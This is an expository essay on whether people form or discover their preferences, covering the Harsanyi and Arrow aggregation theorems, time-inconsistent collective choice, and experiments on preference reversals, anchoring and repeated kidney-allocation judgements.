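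People can still make mistakes. The person who can't digest milk was wrong to think that ice cream was good for her, and the cyclist was wrong to think that he needed a shorter journey. Both made predictions that failed, and both could tell. Dewey's test is less helpful when a trial changes the person who judges the results. The woman who would be delighted with her year in the monastery passes the test easily, and a heavy drinker might also pass it for a while.

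### What guides the choice?

If the woman forms her preference for touring by choosing it, she chooses it either because of things she already wants or for no reason. If her existing wants explain the choice, she has formed nothing new. A choice made for no reason would be as arbitrary as a coin toss.

Dewey accepted the first half of this up to a point. He wrote that judgement always comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear", and that a person must leave some likings unquestioned to have anything to reason with. But she can question any of those likings on another occasion, perhaps because of how this choice turns out, though never all of them at once. The cyclist took it for granted that he didn't want to spend €500 a month on a shorter journey. He could reconsider that next year, judging it by other things he cares about.

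This is a good answer to the view that reasoning about ends requires one final end that is beyond question. It also shows how existing wants can guide a choice without determining it, by ruling out most options and leaving a few.

Callard thinks the music student can be guided by a dim idea of what people who love music get from it, even though her present tastes give her no reason to keep listening. She treats their judgement as better than hers and tries to live up to the standard of her later self. But a recruit to a cult may also have a dim idea of something wonderful and defer to people who seem to have it. To tell the two cases apart, we need some view about which values are worth acquiring, and we can't get that from the recruit's sense of making progress.

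All this may still leave both touring and saving open to the woman. Nozick thought that a decision could support itself if the person adopts a picture of the life she wants to lead that favours the weights she has just given her reasons. Deciding to tour and deciding to save could each support itself equally well in this way. Defenders of the process view should probably admit that nothing makes either choice correct, as Chang does when she says that reasons can run out.

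That admission weakens their position less than it seems to. Suppose the woman tosses a coin, it lands on touring, and she then practises every day, befriends other musicians and defends her choice to her parents. After three years she would very likely have a firm preference for touring, just as if she had agonised over the decision. If so, she forms her preference mostly through what she does after choosing, and the moment of choice matters less than Buchanan and Rizzo suggest.

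### Could anyone tell forming from slow discovery?

A defender of fixed tastes can say instead that the woman always had a taste for touring and took those three years to find it. Both descriptions fit the facts of a single life, since in both she starts out unsure and ends up sure.

Comparing many people can distinguish discovering a preference from forming one. Suppose we randomly assign the guitar or the cello to 1,000 people who can't decide between them, pay for five years of lessons, and then give everyone enough time with the other instrument to know it well. If they are discovering tastes they already had, the assigned instrument shouldn't affect which one they end up preferring, and perhaps 60% of each group will prefer the cello. If they are forming tastes, we might find that 80% of the cello group prefers the cello and only 40% of the guitar group does.

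Stigler and Becker would also predict a gap like this, because the people we gave cellos have built up skill at the cello. We would have to ask something that skill can't affect, such as which instrument they would choose if they lost all their training and had to start again. A gap in those answers would be hard to explain with fixed tastes, although hypothetical questions are poor evidence. It would also help to know whether choosing changes a person's ranking before she has experienced what she chose. Psychologists have looked for such effects in the laboratory, with much smaller stakes.

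Even a large gap wouldn't rule out the view that people discover their preferences. Each person could have had a more complicated taste all along, for the cello if she was given a cello and for the guitar if she was given a guitar. But if we allow such a taste for every possible course of events, we have returned to the function over whole histories, which predicts nothing.

A more modest claim is that facts about the woman now, such as her temperament, already determine what she would come to want on each path. That may be true, and a good psychologist might even predict what she would come to want. We can predict that a baby who grows up in Lisbon will speak Portuguese, but the baby doesn't speak it yet. Likewise, the woman doesn't already prefer touring just because she would come to prefer it if she toured, since she would also come to prefer saving if she saved.

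The two descriptions can make different predictions about groups of people, but the difference may never show in one person's behaviour. It still affects how others ought to treat her. Rizzo takes up an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about patients who have to choose between treatments or write a living will, often with no settled view of what they want. If a patient already had a complete ranking of the options, her consent would mainly confirm that the doctor had understood it correctly, and a doctor who knew it perfectly would have little reason to ask. If she has yet to form a preference, asking her is part of how she forms one. A doctor who acted on a forecast instead would be choosing for her, however accurate the forecast was.

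## Whether a society's preferences can be combined into one function

A doctor can ask a patient what she prefers, but a government considering flooding a valley to generate electricity has to ask millions of people and then combine their answers. The best-known theorems about combining preferences assume that every citizen has a complete and transitive ranking of the options. Defenders of the process view wouldn't accept that assumption, but combining preferences is hard even with it.

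### Harsanyi's case for adding up utilities

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a society has to add up its members' utilities if three premises are true:

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.
- The ranking for society as a whole satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good for society, and if someone also finds it better, it is better for society. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

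The social ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities, in which every weight *w* is positive:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that uses little more than a coin toss. Ann and Bob will each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth 0.6 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth 0.8 to Bob. On society's scale, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts are worth 0. Suppose one banana and one coconut are worth 0.5, whoever gets the banana.

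Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut, his least favorite fruit. Ann finds the apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, and Bob gets a coconut either way. Both are therefore indifferent between this outcome and the gamble. By the Pareto principle, society must be indifferent too, so the outcome is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

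A coin toss could decide who gets what in two ways. In the joint gamble, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the split gamble, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob the strawberry and Ann a coconut. In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the gambles, so society must be too. The split gamble is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.4, or 0.35, so the joint gamble must also be worth 0.35. Since tails in the joint gamble is worth nothing, heads must be worth 0.7, which is the sum of 0.3 and 0.4.

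Someone who cares about equality may object to the coin toss. In the joint gamble Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while in the split gamble one of them is sure to be left with a coconut. The Pareto principle doesn't allow society to prefer the joint gamble on grounds of equality. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society's ranking satisfies independence. Independence requires a society that weights Ann and Bob equally to rank giving Ann the only banana as just as good as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and a society that ranks it higher for that reason violates independence.

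The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. We assumed 0.5 for each person, but 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob would satisfy all three premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule out unequal weights by adding impartiality, the principle that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. Anyone who applies it has to be able to tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off. Aneri had the same problem with her present and future selves.

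Even with equal weights, the function need not add up well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that the theorem is "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense". Suppose Ann and Bob can have 5 units of well-being each, or one can have 10 and the other none. If utility equals well-being, the two outcomes tie. If utility is the square root of well-being, the equal split has the higher total utility, about 4.5 to 3.2. Harsanyi's premises allow either relation between utility and well-being, so Sen is right that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism. But each relation gives a single social function, so his complaint doesn't show that no such function exists.

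The theorem has a more serious limit for a society whose preferences change. As Mongin (2010) notes, Harsanyi starts from a single set of individual preferences. If Ann stops liking apples next year, the theorem again produces a weighted sum, but it doesn't connect next year's weights to this year's. It supports a social function for each moment, but a single function that holds over time requires more assumptions.

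### Arrow's theorem

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow had asked for something more general, a rule that would produce a social ranking from whatever rankings the citizens had, so that it would still work after they changed their minds. A rational community, he wrote, orders its options "once for all" and then picks the highest one available.

Majority voting is the obvious rule to try. Suppose three citizens are considering a large dam, a small dam and no dam:

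| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Large dam | Small dam | No dam |
| Bob | Small dam | No dam | Large dam |
| Carol | No dam | Large dam | Small dam |

Carol wants to keep the valley, but if it has to go, she wants plenty of electricity. Ann and Carol prefer the large dam to the small one, Ann and Bob prefer the small dam to no dam, and Bob and Carol prefer no dam to the large dam. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each citizen's ranking is transitive. If the citizens vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

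Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He set five conditions:

- The rule gives a complete and transitive social ranking for every set of individual rankings it might have to deal with.
- If an option rises in people's rankings and nothing else changes, it doesn't fall in society's.
- Society's choice among some options depends only on how people rank those options.
- Citizens can bring about any social preference if they all want it.
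- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences become society's whatever the others want.

With at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five.

The main argument of the proof needs only two people, Ann and Bob. Suppose society sides with Ann when she prefers the large dam to the small one and Bob disagrees. Both prefer the small dam to no dam, so society does too. By transitivity, society must prefer the large dam to no dam, even though Bob prefers no dam, so Ann prevails on that pair as well. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that she prevails on every pair, which makes her a dictator. If society sides with neither of them, it must be indifferent whenever they disagree. Then it is indifferent between the large and small dams and prefers the small dam to no dam, so it must prefer the large dam to no dam. This is a contradiction, because Ann and Bob disagree about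 that pair and society should therefore be indifferent.

People most often want to drop the third condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Many clubs violate it by scoring candidates by rank. In Arrow's example, three voters give 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four candidates in order of preference. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y drops out and the voters give 3, 2 and 1 points to the rest, x and z tie on 7, although every voter ranked y below x and nobody has changed their mind about x and z.

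### The information Arrow leaves out

Arrow lets the rule for combining preferences use only each citizen's ranking of the options. This excludes how strongly a citizen prefers one option to another and how one citizen's gains compare with another's. Harsanyi includes strength of preference through people's rankings of gambles, and comparisons between people through the weights on each person's utility.

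Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol's utilities are these:

| | Large dam | Small dam | No dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Carol | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The citizens' rankings are the same as before, but the circle is gone because sums can't form one. The small dam wins, mainly because Ann likes it nearly as much as the large one. But if we count Carol's utilities double, building no dam wins with a total of 2.2, so somebody still has to decide how to combine the citizens' scales.

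Arrow refused to do this because he held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen concluded instead that rankings alone are too little to base social decisions on. Sen thought Arrow's restriction was easier to defend for a voting system than for a planner judging what is best for everyone. That seems right, since voters could exaggerate if they were asked how much they cared. Harsanyi argued that people who satisfy his premises act as if they were comparing utilities, even if they think such comparisons are meaningless. A minister who decides against the dam has in effect given Carol a large weight, and we can reasonably ask why.

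### Patient and impatient citizens

A dam costs money now and pays it back over decades, so citizens can disagree about it just because some are more patient than others. Suppose two people have to choose between a shared benefit worth 10 to each of them now and one worth 14 to each of them next year. Both discount exponentially. One has a yearly discount factor of 0.9, which means that a benefit keeps 90% of its value for each year she has to wait. The other's factor is 0.5. They give their utilities equal weight and choose the higher total:

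| | Patient person | Impatient person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 in one year | 12.6 | 7 | 19.6 |
| 10 in five years | 5.9 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| 14 in six years | 7.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 |

Today they take the 10. If the same choice is five years away, they plan to wait for the 14. But when the five years are up, the totals are 20 and 19.6 again, so they break their plan. Neither has changed her mind, since the patient one always wanted to wait and the impatient one never did. The impatient one has almost no influence on the plan because she hardly cares about anything five years off, but once the date arrives, she cares as much as the other.

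Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if people's discount factors differ at all, every method of combining their utility functions that respects unanimity and has no dictator is time-inconsistent. Adding utilities with equal weights is only one such method. In an earlier version, Jackson and Yariv (2011) suggested that one person might behave like a group if she has several motives, some more patient than others. That would explain the choices between apples that don't fit exponential discounting.

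In *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Pakhnin (2021) points out that "dictator" has an unusually broad meaning here, covering anyone whose preferences happen to match society's, even if nobody chose her in advance. A rule that always follows the person with median patience counts as dictatorial, though it sounds quite democratic and would be time consistent.

Majority voting doesn't lead to that rule. Suppose three villagers with yearly discount factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have to divide seven tonnes of fish over three years. Each villager's utility in a year is the logarithm of that year's catch, so an extra tonne adds less when the catch is already large. The middle villager's favourite plan is to catch 4 tonnes, then 2, then 1. It loses by two votes to one to a plan of 4.1, 1.8 and 1.1 tonnes, because the impatient villager wants the extra fish in the first year and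 the patient villager wants the extra fish in the third. Some other plan can beat that one too, and no plan beats all the others.

### Letting the date count

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv assumed more than they needed to. Their proof requires society to judge the future in the same way every year, as our pair do by always using equal weights. Millner and Heal call this property time invariance. A society that gives it up can keep its plans, as long as it changes each person's weight by the following rule:

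wᵢ(t) = wᵢβᵢᵗ / (w₁β₁ᵗ + w₂β₂ᵗ + … + wₙβₙᵗ)

Here *wᵢ* is person *i*'s initial weight, *βᵢ* is her discount factor, and *t* is the number of years that have passed. The two people start with weights of one half each. After five years, the patient person's weight is 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.03), or about 95%, and the impatient person's is about 5%. The 10 is then worth 10 and the 14 is worth 14 × (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 12.3, so they wait, as they had planned.

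The drawback is that society's ranking now depends on the date. The pair take the 10 this year but would refuse it in five years, even though their preferences and options would be the same. Somebody also has to decide which year counts as the start, since a pair who began five years earlier would already choose to wait. The impatient person also loses nearly all her influence, with her weight falling to about 0.3% after ten years.

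Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner splits it equally. Ada spends her share quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who judged every year afresh would give Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha, and Millner and Heal conclude that the planner should take into account what has happened since the inheritance. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, adds that such shifting weights can arise when people share their savings efficiently.

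The story is persuasive about private shares, since Ada has already had her money. It is less persuasive about a shared benefit, because the impatient person in our pair has received only what the patient one also received, yet her weight has fallen to 5%. One could reply that she cared little about this year when they made the plan. But she cares about it now, and holding her to her earlier preference favours her past self over her present one. Even with private shares, the rule can have harsh results. In the standard growth model that Pakhnin reviews, an efficient plan gives the less patient people a share that shrinks towards zero, however small the difference in patience.

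Jackson and Yariv had 60 people in a laboratory choose payments for groups whose members differed in patience, and according to Pakhnin, 59 of them were not time consistent. Millner and Heal object that the experiment couldn't establish this, because the participants made each choice only once and never could break a plan. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, in which the data often fitted the model with shifting weights. Couples may therefore be better at keeping joint plans than the theorem suggests.

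### When the members are replaced

A rule for combining preferences is normally defined for a fixed set of people. Ada and Bertha are both still there after ten years, but over eighty years some of a country's citizens die and new ones are born. Someone has to decide how the rule extends to the new people.

Millner and Heal imagine a country that finds enough oil to last for generations, whose citizens differ in how much they care about their descendants. A planner could add up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live there, and her plan would be time consistent. But the living would have to set aside their own opinions about how much the future matters. Millner and Heal think it more likely that each generation will plan the use of the remaining oil according to its own opinions, and that the next will replace that plan with a different one. Their argument for shifting weights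 doesn't help here, since the young have no reason to accept a smaller say because of what their grandparents enjoyed.

Pakhnin describes a way out that Feng and Ke proposed in 2018. They ask the planner to respect unanimity only when everyone in every generation agrees, including people not yet born. Future people don't discount their own time, so counting them adds weight to later years. If people differ only in patience, the planner can then give everyone some weight and still use a single constant discount factor, as long as it is higher than the least patient person's. For our pair, any factor between 0.5 and 1 would do. With 0.8 the planner always waits for the 14, and with 0.6 she always takes the 10. She keeps her plans in both cases, but the theorem doesn't determine which factor she should use.

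The model behind this result assumes that children inherit their parents' tastes and patience, which would let a planner know what future generations will want. But the grandchildren of the citizens who flooded the valley would rather it had been left alone, and some of them may have come to value wild places because so few were left. The planner's policy can then change the preferences used to judge it, which is the problem von Weizsäcker tried to solve.

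### Whether a society needs a ranking

Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had asked the wrong question. He argued that people can be rational or irrational, but a society has no wants of its own, so there is no reason to expect its decisions to form one consistent ranking. He thought the purpose of voting was to let people who disagree try one option for a while and replace it when a different majority forms.

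On this account, the circle in the vote on the dam is not a defect. If the majority's ranking were always consistent and the same people were always in the majority, everyone else would lose every vote. Because majorities shift, Bob can lose this year and win next year, so everyone has a reason to accept the result. This fits Buchanan's later view that people don't yet know who they will become. If citizens are still finding out what they want, a permanent ranking would be set too early.

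Buchanan's argument works best for decisions that people can reverse. A parliament can raise a tax, see what happens and lower it again, but it can't easily restore a valley it has flooded. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the first choice is permanent, whoever sets the order of the votes may decide the matter for good, unless discussion brings the citizens' rankings closer together first.

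His objection is also weaker against Harsanyi than against Arrow. Harsanyi used "social preference" to mean one person's judgement of what would be best for everyone. A minister deciding on the dam needs such a judgement even if the country has no ranking of its own. But two ministers can weight the citizens differently and both satisfy Harsanyi's premises, so his theorem gives each minister a function but doesn't establish a single function for the country.

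The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson complains more broadly that economists ask too much of the idea of preference, using it to explain what people do, to measure how well off they are and to define what it is rational for them to choose. A preference that explains someone's choice may not measure her welfare. Suppose a woman would gain a lot from cheap electricity but votes against the dam because she thinks the country owes it to future generations to preserve the valley. If a planner treats her vote as a measure of her welfare, he will wrongly conclude that the dam would make her worse off. If he counts only her electricity bill, he leaves out her view of what the country owes future generations.

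Arrow's own answer was to put all of a person's values into her ranking, including her ideas about fairness. He acknowledged that there is no formal way to distinguish a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land from his distaste for the religion of people in Central Africa, and that deciding which should count is itself a value judgement.

Anderson thinks that citizens can also ask what they should do as a group, and act on the answer even if it isn't what each of them would most like for herself. The woman answers that question with her vote, and other citizens can dispute her reasons. A planner who adds up votes by how strongly each voter feels ignores whether the voters' reasons are any good.

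## Whether people have preferences before they are asked

Arrow and Harsanyi both assumed that citizens have their rankings before anyone asks. If so, a person should give the same answer however we ask the question, apart from occasional mistakes. For more than fifty years, psychologists and economists have tested this by asking people the same thing in two different ways.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

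In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) used pairs of bets that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet separately and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

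Someone who would rather play the safer of two bets should want more money to give it up than to give up the riskier one. Yet in one experiment, 127 of 173 students asked a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Careless answers can't easily explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that each student had one true preference behind both answers and sometimes reported the wrong one, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. No combination of true preferences and error rates fitted the results. Students also rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

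Lichtenstein and Slovic also recorded the answers of one man who saw the same pair of bets three times. Each time he chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600, but his prices contradicted that choice. He priced the first bet at 400 points every time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to account for the risk. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, a larger prize on the riskier bet made people more likely to price it higher but no more likely to choose it. The size of the possible loss affected their choices but not their prices.

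In the third experiment, 14 men played for real money after long, careful instructions. Six of them reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so in some. The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of the men out of their answers. Six changed at least one after a little persuasion. Three more gave in when the experimenter explained how to use their answers as a money pump. For example, the man who saw the same pair three times would, at his average prices, buy the riskier bet for about 567 points, swap it for the safer one and sell that for 400. He would then have no bet and about 167 fewer points. The other two men refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

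In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Economists still suspected a flaw in the method, and Grether and Plott (1979) set out to find it in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They expected reversals to disappear once people had money at stake, but people reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet when no money was at stake and 70% when it was.

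The problem also arises outside gambling. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment about a polluted beach. One programme would clean all of it for $750,000 a year, and another would clean part of it for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the two, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good and, judging by their figures, only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

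Cailloux and Destercke argue that we can treat random wavering as noise around a complete ranking, but not shifts that follow predictably from the wording of the question. They conclude that people's rankings are incomplete. A defender of fixed tastes could reply that only choices reveal preferences and that pricing is a bad way to measure them. This reply to preference reversals is reasonable, though it would be stronger with an independent reason to trust the choices.

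### A price from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average price of about $70. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. The students knew that either answer could lead to a real purchase.

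| Average price offered | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16 | $56 |
| Rare wine | $12 | $38 |
| Belgian chocolates | $10 | $21 |

Psychologists call a number that influences people in this way an anchor. The students' offers were orderly in other respects. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness", because the overall price level is arbitrary but the differences between prices make sense.

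They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would consider paying anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she could answer yes or no. If she says yes, she has set a precedent, and from then on she will price the rare wine above $25. Nozick also compared decisions to precedents, but in his account people decide by weighing reasons.

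The students may not have known much about keyboards and wine, so Ariely and colleagues ran another experiment in which people first heard an unpleasant sound through headphones for 30 seconds and knew what they were pricing. They then asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over the next nine rounds, people named the payment they would need to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, but the first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60, and this gap did not close with practice.

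In another experiment, the sounds lasted up to ten minutes and the anchor again came from social security numbers. People with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and people with high numbers for $5.76. At the end, everyone ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the anchor had no effect on this ranking. They may well have known how much they disliked the sound compared with other annoyances, but not how much money would make up for it.

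People also find it hard to make trade-offs that don't involve money. Other participants compared the sound with drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those first asked about one minute of the sound would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would listen for up to 162 seconds.

Later work suggests the effect is usually smaller than this. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, tried to repeat one of the results and concluded that they had failed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new data were entirely consistent with the original. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price people named. For openly random anchors, the correlation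 was 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the six products in the original experiment. A correlation of 0.21 means the random number accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's prices.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 measured effects across many kinds of judgement. In it, anchoring is strong overall but weaker or absent when the number is random or people have an incentive to answer well. Li and colleagues found that incentives made no clear difference, so their effect is still an open question. In both reviews, random numbers have less influence, which helps the fixed-taste view. A shopper may be sensible to take a suggested price as a hint about quality, so only an anchor that carries no information threatens the idea that she already knew what the thing was worth to her.

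### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Charles Plott, who had worked with Grether on the reversals, gave fixed tastes a more careful defence in 1996. According to his "discovered preference hypothesis", people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Plott described three stages:

- A person new to a task acts on impulse and notices only part of what matters. A first-time seller of bets may see the $16 prize and little else.
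- With repeated choices, feedback and real rewards, she learns what each option gives her, and her choices become consistent.
- She then also takes account of how other people are likely to reason, as an experienced bidder does in an auction.

On this account, most laboratory anomalies come from people in the first stage. Their rankings seem to have gaps, but experience can fill each gap in only one way. Anomalies should therefore fade with practice, and people who start with different answers should end up with similar ones.

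Some anomalies fade. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied choices and prices with repetition, feedback and markets. According to Collins and James (2015), reversals became less common under these conditions. But Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in these auctions adjusted their bids in response to the market price. A bidder who follows the market price can become more consistent without learning anything about her own tastes.

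Ariely and colleagues ran auctions with the unpleasant sound, in groups of six to eight people. Some groups had an anchor of 10 cents and others of $1. In each of nine rounds, everyone wrote down the payment they wanted for listening, and the three lowest bidders heard the sound and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Over the rounds, bids within each group drew closer together, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not move closer to each other. For a 60-second sound, the average bid was 67 cents in the low-anchor groups and $2.11 in the high-anchor groups.

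This resembles the imagined experiment of randomly assigning people a guitar or a cello. If the bidders were discovering how much they minded the sound, the groups should have moved towards each other. Plott's defenders can object that 25 minutes is short, and that everyone in a group had the same anchor, so nobody could correct it. Mixed groups would be a fairer test of how real markets behave. But bidders in those groups might agree on a price just by copying one another, so their agreement wouldn't establish that they had discovered how much they minded the sound.

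People may also never get the experience they need to learn what they like. In *Preference Discovery*, Jason Delaney, Sarah Jacobson and Thorsten Moenig invented a set of goods and fixed what each was worth to the participants. The participants began with rough guesses and had to try the goods to learn more. They learned most of the values but not all, and they tried fewer new goods over time. They were most likely to remain wrong about goods that were rare or that they had expected to be poor. Similarly, someone who wrongly thinks she dislikes celeriac doesn't buy it, so she doesn't find out that she likes it.

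This is a good explanation of how a person could have a fixed taste for years without acting on it. But it can't show whether people have such tastes outside the laboratory, because Delaney and colleagues themselves supplied the tastes.

### The same kidney patients again and again

People may not have formed a preference about a 30-second noise because few have strong feelings about one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied a more serious choice, which was who should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney. They read eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a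 transplant would add. The main results come from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. To stop people from remembering them, the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and which patient was on the left. On average, people departed from their more common answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time. They changed their answers least when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more when the facts were evenly divided. Someone who saw a pair six times and tossed a coin each time would depart from her more common answer about 34% of the time.

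Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes can't be just random noise, since people changed their answers more in cases they found difficult. But a fixed ranking with some noise would produce the same pattern. Suppose a person gives each patient a score, and the odds that she picks the higher-scoring one depend on the gap between the scores:

ln(odds of choosing A over B) = score of A − score of B

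A person whose scores for two options never change can still give different answers when asked repeatedly. If option A scores 2 points more than option B, she picks A 88% of the time. If the gap is only 0.2 points, she picks A 55% of the time, so her answer changes often.

The researchers have better evidence of real change. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often a person's models from two sessions made the same predictions. The longer the time between sessions, the less often the predictions matched. If each person had a fixed ranking and a constant amount of noise, the time between sessions wouldn't affect this. But the correlation was only −0.12, so any drift over these few days was small.

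People also differed in how they changed. Keswani and colleagues divided them by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple method and relied more and more on the most important facts |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in a similar way, from a more complicated start |
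| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many facts in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing how much weight each fact received |

The 153 people in the last group also answered faster than the 55 above them, so some may have thought less carefully. AI models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one, depending on the method.

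Suppose a woman is asked twice which of two patients should get a kidney, and she chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Friday. Her answers fit three explanations. She may have preferred A all along and misread a line on Friday, she may have thought about it during the week and changed her mind, or she may have had no preference on either day and come up with an answer each time.

More answers from each person help distinguish a change of mind from random choice, but only up to a point. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would still have about a one-in-six chance of switching exactly once, which can look like a change of mind (three As followed by three Bs, for example). With 404 people, many sequences like this could occur by luck.

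Even a real change in how a person decides can have more than one cause. The people who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired after judging 180 pairs of patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers who look only at choices can't distinguish these explanations, so they also need to ask people for their reasons.

### How the four views cope with the evidence

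Defenders of fixed tastes can treat most of the kidney results as noise around a stable ranking, and they can accept preference reversals that fade with practice. They have more difficulty explaining why different groups' bids did not converge and why some people consistently reverse their preferences with money at stake.

These experiments also weaken one attraction of Stigler and Becker's theory, that it correctly predicts that people buy less when prices rise. Ariely and colleagues found that people responded just as sensibly to changes in the length of the sound, although the general level of their answers came from an arbitrary number. They also cite Becker's own 1962 point that shoppers who chose at random within their budgets would buy less of a good as its price rose. The fact that people buy less at higher prices is therefore weak evidence that they have stable tastes.

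The ideal-reflection view fits these results better, because its defenders expect people to make mistakes before they reflect. Nine of the 11 men in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews changed at least one answer when the experimenter pointed out the conflict. But a man can remove a reversal by changing either his choice or his price, and consistency doesn't determine which he should keep. The experimenter also pressed harder and harder, so some may simply have given in. An experiment would count against this view only if it gave people different starting points, let them reflect properly and found that they still disagreed, and none of these experiments did that.

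Reversals are a particular problem for the many-selves view. Pettigrew's formula needs a definite score from each self, but a student who chooses one bet and prices the other higher an hour later is surely the same self throughout. Small changes in a score can change which option wins. If asking differently lowered the score Aneri's later self gives police work from 10 to 8, the police job would no longer win when she counts both selves equally.

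The process view fits these results best, since its defenders expect people to lack some preferences until a question or a choice makes them form one. But much of a person's ranking seems to exist beforehand. In the easiest kidney cases, people gave their usual answer about 94% of the time, and hardly anyone values ordinary wine above a better one. The missing preferences are mostly about trade-offs between unlike things, such as money and noise, or touring and a pension.

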